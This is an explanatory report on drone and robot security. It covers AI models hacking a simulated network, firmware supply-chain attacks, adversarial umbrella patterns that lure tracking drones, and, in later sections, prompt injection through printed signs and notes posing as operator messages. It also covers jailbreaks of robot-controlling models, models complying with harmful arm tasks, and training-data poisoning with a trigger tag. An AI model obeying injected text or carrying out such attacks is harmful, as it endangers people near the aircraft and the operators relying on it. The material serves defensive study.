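Moving through an organisation's network used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but AI models can now do much of this work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and its designers had not planted a weakness for the models to find.

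GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI first reported a model completing its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April.

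The test favoured the models because AISI had turned off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions that the result does not show that anyone using the public version could break into a real company. The target was a company network, so the result is more relevant to a drone operator's office network than to the aircraft or dock.

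Some of these conditions are less reassuring for a small agency, because a fire department may have nobody watching its network at night, much like the simulated company. At the median speed, an intrusion that began at 6 p.m. on Friday would finish at about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday.

Safeguards on public models also matter less if an attacker can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. In 2025 AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on hacking tasks. It later measured smaller gaps, but warned that this later result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the best models' most recent jumps.

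*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his Romo robot vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The assistant probably made it easier to find the flaw that gave him access to the other vacuums, but it did not cause the flaw.

Defenders can use the same models. During a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several of them to search a test version of their own research platform and found a previously unknown flaw that let attackers impersonate other users. A drone vendor could search its own servers the same way. A police department would normally need the vendor's permission to search them, and the best time to ask is before signing the contract.

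### What protection costs in response time

Even a short delay is noticeable in a programme that launches as fast as the one in Sterling Heights. CISA recommends several of the protections below but does not estimate how much they slow a response. The times here are rough assumptions, so an agency should measure its own.

CISA advises agencies to keep drones from connecting directly to their main network. An agency can divide its network into segments and control the traffic between them, or leave an air gap, meaning no connection at all. A firewall between segments adds a few milliseconds of delay. With an air gap, a dispatcher has to read the address aloud while the operator types it in. If that takes 30 seconds, a 20-second launch takes 50 seconds, and the operator may mishear the street name.

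A gateway that passes only a location and an incident number from dispatch to the drone system is a good compromise. Drones can still launch quickly, and an intruder in the vendor's cloud can't use the gateway to reach dispatch. A power company can usually accept stricter separation. Its crews can carry routine inspection photographs to the office on a memory card, which adds a few hours but keeps the drones separate from the network that controls the grid.

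**Least privilege** means giving each account only the access its job requires. The dispatch software's key lets it send a location but not steer a drone, and the account that uploads recordings can add evidence but not delete it. This doesn't delay an ordinary call, but if the only operator on duty lacks permission for a particular drone, telephoning a supervisor could take several minutes. An emergency override can avoid the wait by giving any trained operator control for an hour and alerting the supervisor immediately. An intruder could use the override too, so someone must be awake to receive the alert.

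**Short-lived credentials.** A stolen login is useful only until it expires. If theft is equally likely at any point in the login's life, the thief has half of that life left on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day login and 4 hours for one that lasts an 8-hour shift. Logging in at the start of a shift doesn't delay any calls, but if the login service fails just before a shift change, the incoming operators can't log in.

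CISA also recommends a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Sheh and colleagues point out that a phone code is a poor choice for a drone that an agency uses to help restore communications, because the phone network may be down when the operator needs the code. A physical security key that plugs into the computer works without the phone network.

Some of CISA's advice does not suit programs that use drones as first responders. CISA tells operators to turn on a local mode that stops the drone from sharing data in flight, and not to stream live video to the internet. A pilot on site can do this, but a remote operator needs the video to fly safely, and firefighters need it before they arrive. An agency with docked drones can encrypt the video and limit who sees it, but it can't fully follow this advice.

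A fire station can prepare for a cloud outage by keeping a spare controller near the dock and connecting it to the drone by direct radio. If a firefighter needs three minutes to fetch the controller and start the drone, the flight is delayed by three minutes rather than cancelled. Brookhaven's rooftop pilots could probably take over faster, but the city has to pay them to be there. The spare controller also needs its own key, so the station has to keep the controller locked up but easy to reach.

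The agency should practise with the internet disconnected, so that it finds out before a real fire whether any controllers need to log in through the same cloud service. If a vendor goes out of business, the outage is permanent. Sheh and colleagues warn that a cloud service may have learned good routes from an organisation's past use, and that this knowledge probably won't transfer to a replacement. The agency can at least keep its own copies of its maps, flight settings and recordings.

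## Software updates and the supply chain

An update can replace the software behind every protection described so far, including message signing, the tests on satellite readings and the response to a lost link. Every drone of one model normally gets the same update, so an attacker who alters it could reach a whole fleet without going near an aircraft. Two drone companies, one Australian and one German, suffered intrusions in 2026 that may have put their updates at risk. There is no public evidence that a drone flew with altered software in either case.

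### From developer to vehicle

An autopilot company writes some of a drone's software and takes the rest from elsewhere. The flight code may come from PX4 or ArduPilot, the radio driver from a chip manufacturer, and dozens of small libraries from volunteers. These suppliers and the makers of the drone's parts form its supply chain.

A build system, usually a shared server, turns all this code into firmware, a file the drone's processor can run. The company signs the file and uploads it to a download site. The operator's ground control station or dock downloads it and passes it to the drone, where a small program called a bootloader installs it. A drone needs several of these files, because its radio, battery and motor controllers each run their own software.

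Unlike MAVLink signatures, which depend on a shared secret key, firmware signatures use a pair of keys that the company generates. The company keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and puts the public key, which can only check them, in every drone. A thief who takes a drone apart therefore still can't sign firmware.

To sign a release, the company computes a hash of the file and applies the private key to it. The drone computes the hash of the file it receives and uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the code is safe or that the person was authorized to sign it.

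A drone that checks signatures only when installing software can still run altered code if someone writes to its memory another way, such as through a debugging port. Secure boot repeats the check whenever the drone powers on. Permanent code in the processor checks the bootloader, which checks the autopilot software before running it. An intruder who exploits a flaw after start-up can still take control until the next restart, and perhaps again afterwards if the flaw remains.

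Old firmware is also a risk, because its signature stays valid. If version 5 has a serious flaw and version 6 fixes it, an attacker could reinstall version 5 and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the drone can store the lowest version number it will accept and reject anything older. The attacker could still block downloads so the drone never receives version 6. Some update systems therefore put an expiry date on the signed list of current versions, so an expired list triggers a warning.

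Drones vary in how many of these protections they have. ArduPilot, for example, supports signature checks at start-up on many boards, but only after someone installs a secure bootloader and a key.

### Taking over the site, the build or the key

| What the attacker controls | Does the drone accept altered firmware? | What else the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | Not if it checks signatures | Block updates, offer old versions, steal customers' passwords |
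| Build system | Yes, because the company signs the result | Add hidden code that the programmers never see |
| Signing key | Yes | Sign any file, though the attacker still has to deliver it |

A download site can have the same weaknesses as any other website. Xubuntu (2025), a project that publishes a version of the Linux operating system, described how an intruder got in through a vulnerable part of its website and changed the download links. The problem was first reported on 15 October 2025, and over the next four days staff at Canonical, which maintains the website's software, removed the intruder's code and secured the site. An intruder can change a link without access to a project's code or signing keys. A signature would expose the false file only if the user or the device checks it.

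The build system is a more valuable target because its output gets a genuine signature. In December 2024 a security researcher reported two flaws in a service that builds custom firmware for OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers. OpenWrt's *Security Advisory 2024-12-06-1* (2024) explains that a user could hide commands in the name of a requested software package. The build system would run them and produce malicious firmware signed with the legitimate key.

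The other flaw could let an attacker deliver that firmware to other people. The service stored each build under a hash of the request so that it could reuse the build for identical requests, but it kept only 48 bits of the hash. An attacker could therefore search for a malicious request with the same shortened hash as a legitimate one, and the service would give the malicious build to users who made the legitimate request.

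The OpenWrt attacker could test guesses on their own computer, whereas someone guessing a 48-bit MAVLink signature has to send each guess to the drone. A graphics card that computes 20 billion hashes a second would need about four hours.

OpenWrt's *Attended Sysupgrade Server CVE-2024-54143* records that the developers stopped the service about four hours after the report and installed a fix less than three hours later. They found no sign of an attack in the build logs from the previous seven days, but someone could have used the flaw earlier.

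A stolen signing key is harder to fix because every drone uses the matching public key to verify updates. The company has to replace that public key in every drone, which may mean replacing hardware if the key is permanent. A company can keep its private key in a tamper-resistant device and require two employees to approve each release, but neither precaution helps if an intruder altered the file before they approved it. Building the file again on a separate computer can reveal the change if the same source code always produces an identical file. A second build would not reveal poisoned training data in a vision model, because both builds would include the same model.

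### The hijacking of CubePilot's domain

The Australian company CubePilot makes autopilots and navigation equipment for drones used in surveying, search and rescue, agriculture and defence. On 24 July 2026 an intruder took control of the DNS settings for one of its domains, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). DNS converts a website's name into the numerical address of a server, so the intruder could send CubePilot's visitors to a different server.

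A browser would normally warn visitors that a false server had no valid certificate for CubePilot's domain. But the organisations that issue certificates often check only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular change to its DNS settings. Anyone who has hijacked those settings can pass this check. Antipov (2026) points out in *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot* that the intruder obtained certificates for all the domain's subdomains, so browsers showed an ordinary secure connection.

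CubePilot regained control the same day, revoked the certificates and informed the Australian authorities. It also took its forum, documentation and services for drone manufacturers offline. Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of ‘security incident’* (2026) quotes an early post in which CubePilot's chief executive, Philip Rowse, said only that an incident had affected "certain CubePilot systems".

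The company later told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had checked the files. It considered earlier downloads safe. It also warned that the intruder might have obtained passwords entered on its sites on 24 July, and asked customers to confirm payment requests by telephone. The last request suggests it was worried about fraud as well as sabotage.

At the end of July, CubePilot had neither confirmed nor ruled out tampering with its firmware. It doesn't appear to have published the result of its check by early December, so it is still unknown whether anyone received an altered file.

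The hijacking would have let the intruder offer visitors a fake firmware file, but a drone that checks signatures should have rejected it. Many CubePilot autopilots run ArduPilot firmware, which the ArduPilot project distributes from its own site, so customers who downloaded it there may have avoided the hijacked domain. The stolen passwords could be a longer-lasting problem, because an engineer at a drone manufacturer might have used the same password for the forum and the company's build server.

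A company can ask its domain provider to lock its domain settings so that any change needs an extra confirmation. It can also monitor the public logs where issuers record new certificates and get an alert when one appears for its domain. The alert wouldn't stop a hijacking, but it could reveal one within minutes.

### The attack on Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a drone manufacturer near Munich, supplies the German military and Ukraine. The company says it detected a security incident in late October 2026 and that its early findings pointed to an active attack by hostile actors. It says its staff and the authorities have contained the threat. It also confirmed that the attack disrupted its operations (Paganini, 2026, *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack*).

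Unnamed security sources told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that attackers had entered the network of the German drone maker Quantum Systems and put malware in an update for Qbase, the company's mission-planning software, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı*. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

The German military temporarily stopped flying the company's drones. Rundschau Online's *Lieferant der Bundeswehr* (2026) describes the halt as a precaution, and 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) says it covered all of the military's drones from the company. Antipov's *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю. Для этого хватило одного заражённого обновления* (2026) attributes the grounding to hackers and a single infected update, but they caused it only indirectly, because the military decided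 to stop the flights.

Whether any customer installed the update is important but unknown. *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls the attack a failure and reports the company's position that there is no risk. *Der Spiegel*'s sources could still be right, since a company can catch a malicious update before any customer runs it.

Malware in mission-planning software would run first on a ground computer, where it could copy planned routes or change them before the operator sends them to the aircraft. Secure start-up on the aircraft wouldn't detect this, because the aircraft's software would be genuine and the altered route would come from a trusted computer. The aircraft could limit the damage by refusing routes that cross a fixed boundary, provided the planning computer can't change that boundary.

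### One fault in 100 vehicles

A common-cause failure is one fault or attack that disables many vehicles at once because they share a component. An average failure rate can hide this risk. If each drone in a fleet of 100 is out of action on 1% of days, the fleet could be missing one drone every day, or all 100 on the same day once every 100 days.

If each drone in a fleet of 100 is out of action on 1% of days, an average of one drone is out of action each day, whether the faults are independent or shared. If they are independent, every drone works on about 37% of days (0.99¹⁰⁰). If they all come from one piece of shared software, every drone works on 99% of days and none works on the other 1%.

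| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number out of action | 1 | 1 |
| Days with every drone working | 37% | 99% |
| Days with five or more out of action | 0.3% | 1% |
| Days with all 100 out of action | Practically none (10⁻¹⁹⁸%) | 1%, or three to four a year |
| Benefit of ten spare drones of the same model | Cover the losses on almost any day | None on the day of the fault |

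Real fleets have both kinds of fault. If shared faults account for one-twentieth of that 1%, the whole fleet stops on 0.05% of days, or about once every five and a half years. An agency could fly for years without a fleet-wide failure, so a good maintenance record is weak evidence that one won't happen.

If an agency buys 50 drones from each of two manufacturers, and each manufacturer's software fails independently on 1% of days, half the fleet stops on about 2% of days, but the whole fleet stops only about once in 27 years. The benefit shrinks if both manufacturers use the same autopilot or satellite receiver. The agency also has to train its crews on two systems and monitor both manufacturers, and an intruder who needs access to only one drone has more ways in.

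### Grounding the fleet

In discussing AI, Sheh and colleagues write that grounding a fleet "is not a viable risk control to impose". A human driver who keeps crashing can lose their licence while everyone else goes on driving. But a fleet of drones with the same AI effectively has one driver, so banning that driver grounds the whole fleet. The same reasoning applies to any other software that the whole fleet shares.

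The German military grounded its Quantum Systems drones anyway, which was probably sensible while it was unclear whether an update was safe. In 2019, CubePilot similarly told owners of its Cube Black autopilot not to fly because of a hardware fault. It later allowed flights under certain conditions, after new ground control software made affected units easier to identify.

Grounding can therefore work as a short emergency measure, but how long an operator can keep a fleet grounded depends on the fleet's job. A power company can postpone routine inspections for two weeks with little disruption. A fire department that relies on docked drones loses its early view of every fire, and a hazardous materials team may have to send in a person. Grounding also makes it easier for an attacker to stop a fleet, because raising a credible suspicion about an update can be enough, without crashing any aircraft.

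An agency can reduce the disruption from a halt by keeping a few drones of a different make, preferably with a different autopilot. It should also decide in advance who can order a halt and what evidence would justify ending it. Otherwise, a precautionary halt could last until the vendor finishes an investigation, and CubePilot's customers may have waited months for a result.

### Rules based on country of origin

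US policy on drone supply chains has focused on where the equipment comes from. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States. On 22 December 2025 it added foreign-made drones and critical components, such as flight controllers, navigation systems, cameras and batteries, to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get approval. Models the FCC had already approved remained legal to sell and fly.

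In January 2026 the FCC granted exemptions until the start of 2027 for drones and components on the US defence department's Blue UAS list of vetted products, and for products with enough American content to count as domestic under federal buying rules. In February, DJI asked a federal appeals court to overturn the listing.

Software updates are one of the strongest parts of the security case against Chinese-made drones. In 2024 CISA and the FBI warned that updates controlled by Chinese companies could add hidden data collection, and that Chinese law could give the state access to the data. Signed code and secure start-up wouldn't block such an update, because the manufacturer would sign it. A hostile government could also cut off parts or updates during a crisis.

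DJI replies that the US government has published no evidence to support the listing, and it regards the restrictions as protectionist. Congress gave US security agencies a year to review DJI's products. DJI repeatedly asked for the review, but the deadline passed without a public audit. The errors in DJI's cloud services described earlier show carelessness, but they aren't evidence that the company spies for a government.

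DJI's demand for evidence is reasonable, but an audit could settle only part of the dispute. Auditors can examine what the current firmware does and where it sends data, but not an update that nobody has written yet. An audit also can't remove a government's power to compel a company, so even one that finds no problems won't convince someone who mainly fears a future order from Beijing.

CubePilot is from Australia and Quantum Systems is from Germany, both U.S. allies, and the known problem in each case was an intruder. The FCC's listing is broad enough to cover hardware made in those countries, but moving production to an American factory wouldn't have secured CubePilot's DNS settings or Quantum Systems' network. The rules also leave approved drones in service and are difficult to apply to open-source software, which people all over the world write.

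A manufacturer's origin may still matter despite these two cases. Both became public after the companies detected intruders, but a manufacturer acting on its government's orders could send out an ordinary signed update, and customers might never notice. Rules on origin may reduce that risk, but a buyer who follows them still has to ask how the manufacturer protects its build system and keys.

Sheh and colleagues note a related gap in the Blue UAS list and in Green UAS, a similar list from the trade association AUVSI. Both focus on the manufacturer, including its cybersecurity and suppliers, more than on how the buyer connects the drone to other systems. A drone on either list can still expose a police network if its dock is badly configured.

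The rules could also make some fleets less secure. A small police department that can't buy a new DJI model or afford an approved alternative may keep its old drones after DJI stops patching their software.

### Component lists

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, gives the name, version and supplier of each piece of software in a product. When researchers find a flaw in a radio driver, an operator with good lists can identify the affected drones in minutes instead of having to ask every vendor. Sheh and colleagues warn that even the vendor may not fully know what AI its product contains, because the AI can come from several suppliers down the chain.

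A list's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the records that people check it against. The official entry for the missing authentication in PX4, for example, named only a simulator build. A list drawn up from the developers' plans also won't show code that an intruder added during the build.

Component lists can reveal parts that different products share. If two brands of drone use the same autopilot, an agency that buys both has less protection from common-cause failures than it may think. The list should include hardware for the same reason. After the 2019 warning, Cube Black owners had to connect their autopilots to a computer and check the settings to find out which sensors they had.

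### Staged release and rollback

An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few drones first. This helps whether an intruder altered the update or a programming mistake makes drones crash. Suppose five drones out of 100 get the update and make 50 flights between them. If the update causes a problem on one flight in 20, the chance of seeing at least one problem is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If it causes a problem on one flight in 1,000, the chance is only 5%. Malware that waits for a particular date might cause no problems during these flights.

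Attackers can also send a malicious update only to selected users. DomainTools' *Fourteen Newsletters and Fifteen Winters* describes an attack on the update system of the text editor Notepad++ that lasted from late 2025 into early 2026. The attackers did not change the editor's source code. They diverted a small group of targets to altered installers, while most users still received genuine updates. DomainTools attributes the attack, with moderate to high confidence, to a group aligned with China.

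A police force could check for this kind of attack by comparing the hash of its firmware file with those of other forces' files, since copies of the same release should have the same hash. Asking whether other forces had noticed anything wrong wouldn't rule out an attack. The force should also download each release only once, test that file and install it on the rest of the fleet, because a second download might be different.

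If the trial goes badly, the operator needs to be able to restore the old version, a step called rollback. Some devices have room for two copies of their firmware. The update goes into the spare space, and if the new version fails to start, the bootloader returns to the old one. A problem that appears only in flight won't trigger this automatic rollback, so the operator also needs a way to start one after the drone has landed.

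Rollback conflicts with protection against old versions. One solution is a separate security number, which the developer raises only after fixing a serious flaw. Versions 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 might all have security number 4, so an operator can move freely between them. If version 6.4 fixes a serious flaw, it gets number 5, and a drone that has installed it will reject the earlier versions. If 6.4 then causes crashes, the developer has to release 6.3 again with the security fix and the new number.

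The operator should try a rollback on a real drone before an emergency because, for instance, the update may have converted the drone's settings to a format that the old version misreads. Learned software needs more testing, because correcting one mistake can cause new errors elsewhere. Sheh and colleagues recommend monitoring, extensive tests and rollback for AI whose decisions people can't trace. They doubt that an operator can do this without considerable resources and help from its suppliers, and they leave open whether anyone who lacks these should deploy such AI.

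### Updating too slowly

A drone that has not received an update still has the flaws that the update would fix. The danger can increase once the update is released, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the developer changed.

Briefly testing an update on a few drones first adds much less exposure than a slow maintenance schedule. If an agency updates five drones on the day of release and the other 95 four days later, the fleet spends 95 × 4 = 380 drone-days with the old flaw. If it updates all 100 drones once every three months, the average wait is about 45 days, for a total of 4,500 drone-days.

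A short wait can also give the developer time to discover a problem. A CubePilot customer who installed new firmware as soon as it appeared could have used a file from the hijacked site, but one who waited a week would probably have seen the warning first. Waiting a few days is therefore a good default for routine updates. If an update fixes a serious flaw that attackers can exploit over the internet, the agency should probably install it within hours, or disconnect the drones until it has finished a trial of the update.

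Some urgent fixes don't come as updates. CYVIATION, the company that found the PX4 flaw, urged operators to fix it immediately by changing their settings. An agency that installs every update on time could still miss a fix like this, so someone has to read the advisories and check the settings on each drone.

Other flaws never get a fix, because the part can't accept new software or the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. The operator can then isolate the drone from other systems, restrict it to jobs where a failure would do little harm, or retire it.

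## Attacks on learned perception and language-model control

An attacker can misdirect a drone running genuine, up-to-date software by putting something in front of its camera. The attacker needs no access to the drone's radio, servers or updates. A printed pattern or sign may be enough if the software that steers the drone acts on whatever the camera records.

### From image to movement

A camera image is a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue. A detector, a model trained on labelled pictures, turns this grid into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. A tracker then follows one box from frame to frame by storing a picture of the target from the moment the operator selected it and searching each new frame for the region that matches best.

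Control software turns the box into movement. If the box drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left to centre it. Most drones that follow a person judge distance by the size of the box, as Xie, Fakih and colleagues explain in *FlyTrap* (2025). With the focal length measured in pixels, camera geometry gives:

height in the image = focal length × true height / distance

When a person walks away, the box around them in the drone's camera image shrinks, so the drone flies forward until the box is back to its original size. This works only if the box always surrounds the same object. Suppose a drone is 12 metres from a person 1.8 metres tall, and the box shrinks to surround only a patch 0.6 metres tall on something the person is holding. The drone will advance until the patch looks as tall as the person did, which happens at a distance of 12 × 0.6 / 1.8 = 4 metres.

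### Why a pattern can mislead a model

Training adjusts a model's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. This process does not require the model to rely on the features people use to recognise an object, such as a car's wheels and windows, so a detector may also depend on textures that nobody would notice.

Small changes to many pixels can together change the label a model gives an image. In the simplest models, the score for a label is the sum of each pixel value multiplied by a weight. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring sign. If an attacker raises each value by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That may be enough to change the label, though a person would see almost no difference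 in the image. Real detectors are more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of one can calculate how each pixel affects its error and adjust the pixels repeatedly in small steps.

Outdoors the attacker can't adjust every pixel, so researchers usually print a strong pattern on a small surface. People can see it but may take it for decoration. The pattern also has to work from viewpoints the attacker can't predict, so the attacker looks for one pattern that does well on average:

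*δ*\* = the pattern *δ* that maximises E[*L*(*f*(*x* with *δ*, seen under *t*), *y*)]

Here *x* is the scene, *f* is the model, *y* is the correct answer and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. E is the average over many random conditions *t*, each with its own distance, angle and lighting. A pattern that causes an error of 0.9 at 10 metres but none at 20 or 30 metres averages 0.3, so the attacker would prefer one that causes an error of 0.5 at all three distances. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead minimises the average difference between the model's answer and that one.

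### Cars from above, and an umbrella

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patterns on or near cars and photographed them from above. The patterns made the detector much worse at finding the cars. No aircraft was acting on the detector's output, so the attack changed only that output.

Adversarial patterns are difficult to print because ink can't reproduce every colour on a screen. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) restricts its patterns to colours that measured inks can produce, for cameras looking almost straight down. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) also examines the loss between screen and print.

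FlyTrap, which its developers at the University of California, Irvine, presented at the 2026 NDSS security symposium, goes further and makes real drones move. The person being followed opens a patterned umbrella and points it at the drone's camera. The tracker's box shrinks to part of the pattern, and the drone comes closer. The attacker might then catch it with a net gun or knock it down. A suspect could do this to a police drone, though Xie and colleagues note that a stalking victim might also do it to a stalker's drone in self-defence.

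If the box shrinks to one fixed patch, the drone stops once that patch looks large enough. The team therefore also designed patterns that lead the tracker to progressively smaller areas as the drone approaches and its camera picks up more detail. For the averaging described above, software varied the umbrella's tilt, rotation, brightness and colour during the design.

The team first attacked a drone it had built, with full knowledge of the tracking model. For safety, a person carried the drone forward until the box regained its original size. Starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres. Only the two umbrellas with the progressive design brought the drone within half a metre, and they did so in every run. All the umbrellas scored 100% at bringing the drone within 9 metres, but that figure means little because some runs started closer than that.

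The team then flew three commercial drones without knowing how their tracking software worked, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 flights | 3 flights | None |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started within range | Started within range | 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started within range | Started within range | 8 flights |

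These flights are better evidence than the test with the carried drone, because the aircraft moved the wrong way under their own control. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller showed the tracking box shrinking to part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second, so the pattern was probably working as intended. The success rates are rough, since six successes in ten flights are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It lacked the progressive design, and its pattern looked a little like a standing person.

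### When a model plans in words

A detector can only give labels it was trained on. A vision-language model accepts an image and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "land on an empty roof", and writes a plan in words. Other software converts the plan into a waypoint or a speed, and the autopilot flies it. This avoids having to program a rule for every kind of roof. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how research drones have moved towards such models, but lists several barriers to real use, including the gap between simulation and reality and the difficulty of running large models on a small aircraft's computer.

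The model converts the image and the sentence into the same kind of internal numbers before it writes the plan. The words on any sign in the image become part of the same input as the operator's words, and nothing reliably marks which of them are orders. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) attributes such attacks to language models' inability to reliably tell data from instructions. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) reports that robots often treat text in their surroundings as true. Message signing does not stop these attacks, because the order that reaches the autopilot comes from the drone's own planner.

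The first well-known attacks on such robots used the operator's channel for giving instructions. RoboPAIR (Robey and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to write and revise requests until another model, which controls a robot, complies with a harmful one. Its targets included a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and Unitree's Go2 robot dog. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) describes it as working on both simulated and real platforms. RoboPAIR showed that a model's training to refuse harmful requests did not reliably carry over to physical actions. But the attacker had to be able to give the robot instructions, which a stranger on the street normally can't do.

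### Misleading signs

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, removed that requirement by putting the instruction on a sign. Their software uses a language model to generate short phrases, tests them on the target model, then searches for the phrase and colours that work best over a set of images. The attacker needs to query the target model and know the standing instructions the vehicle's designers gave it, but doesn't need the model's weights.

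The team tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B. In the landing task, the model chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the search task, it looked for a police car, and the sign was on a civilian car. In the driving task, it chose an action based on street photographs. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's aim, without and with the sign. The first three rows use images that the team did not use to design the sign.

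| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simulated images | 0 | 71 | 22 | 52 |
| Police car search, simulated images | 0 | 91 | 15 | 67 |
| Driving, street photographs | 2 | 82 | 33 | 51 |
| Robot car, printed sign on another vehicle | 4 | 88 | 17 | 54 |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4 | 93 | 17 | 42 |

Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving images, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points of the 51% rate with a sign.

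For the last two rows, the team placed printed signs in front of a small robot car blocked by another vehicle and photographed the scene with the robot car's camera. The score counts how often the model answered that the car should proceed, not collisions. GPT-4o sometimes noted that the car might hit something but still recommended going forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

The team also let the model control a drone in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when there was one. No real aircraft landed in the wrong place in any of these tests.

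### Newer models

GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer results are mixed. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether text overlaid on pictures changed how seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned to edit an image or handle household objects. GPT-5 could read the text but usually left it out of the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it more often, including when it was harmful.

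GPT-5's behaviour seems safe when text is misleading, but it could be dangerous when the text is a genuine warning. For example, a ground robot that ignores a "road closed" sign may drive into a hole. Chang and colleagues therefore also tested helpful text, such as a notice that an appliance was out of use, and found that most models were more likely to follow misleading text than helpful text.

Samarakoon and colleagues put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables. They gave photographs of the table to three models and scored the resulting plans without carrying them out on the arm. With the notes present, GPT-4o produced the attacker's plan in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. None of the models produced it when the note was friendly and contained no instruction.

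The content of the note mattered a great deal. Labels that merely described a basket never worked. Notes that posed as a system, operator or safety message worked in 57 to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the task. The models' written explanations also help to show where the protection came from:

attack success = chance of mentioning the note × chance of obeying it once mentioned

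For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or 27%, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207, or 5%. Qwen's figure is lower mostly because it usually rejected the notes it mentioned, though it also mentioned them less often.

The most recent figures are worse. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as controllers of robot arms, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the instruction was openly harmful. Instructions hidden in the material a model was working with succeeded in 82 to 91% of cases. These percentages match 9 or 10 successes out of 11, so the differences between models on this measure may be due to chance. A more capable model was also better at finishing the harmful task. When GPT-6 Astra used more reasoning, its rate of unsafe outcomes across all kinds of test rose from 72% to 94%.

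These studies suggest that better models will not solve the problem without specific work on it. Their tasks and scoring differ, so the results do not show a trend from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can reach the training data may not need to put anything unusual in front of the camera later. Suppose a power company trains a model to find cracked insulators and tests it on 10,000 images, 20 of which show defects. The model misses one defect and makes no other error:

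accuracy = 9,999 / 10,000 = 99.99%

Accuracy mostly reflects the 9,980 images without defects, so a model that never reported a defect would score 99.8%. The share of defects found is more informative, and here it is 19 out of 20, or 95%.

Neither figure covers an attacker who wants one particular defect missed, such as a contractor who installed a faulty batch of insulators. If the one missed image shows the contractor's insulator, the attack has succeeded on its only target, but the accuracy is still 99.99% because an average over all images counts every miss equally, including the one the attacker chose.

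The contractor could arrange the miss by supplying some of the training pictures. Ten of them might show cracked insulators with a small yellow tag, all labelled as sound. The model may then learn that a yellow tag means a sound insulator. Unless the test images include cracked insulators with tags, the model could score 100% despite this flaw. The contractor could then tie yellow tags to the faulty batch.

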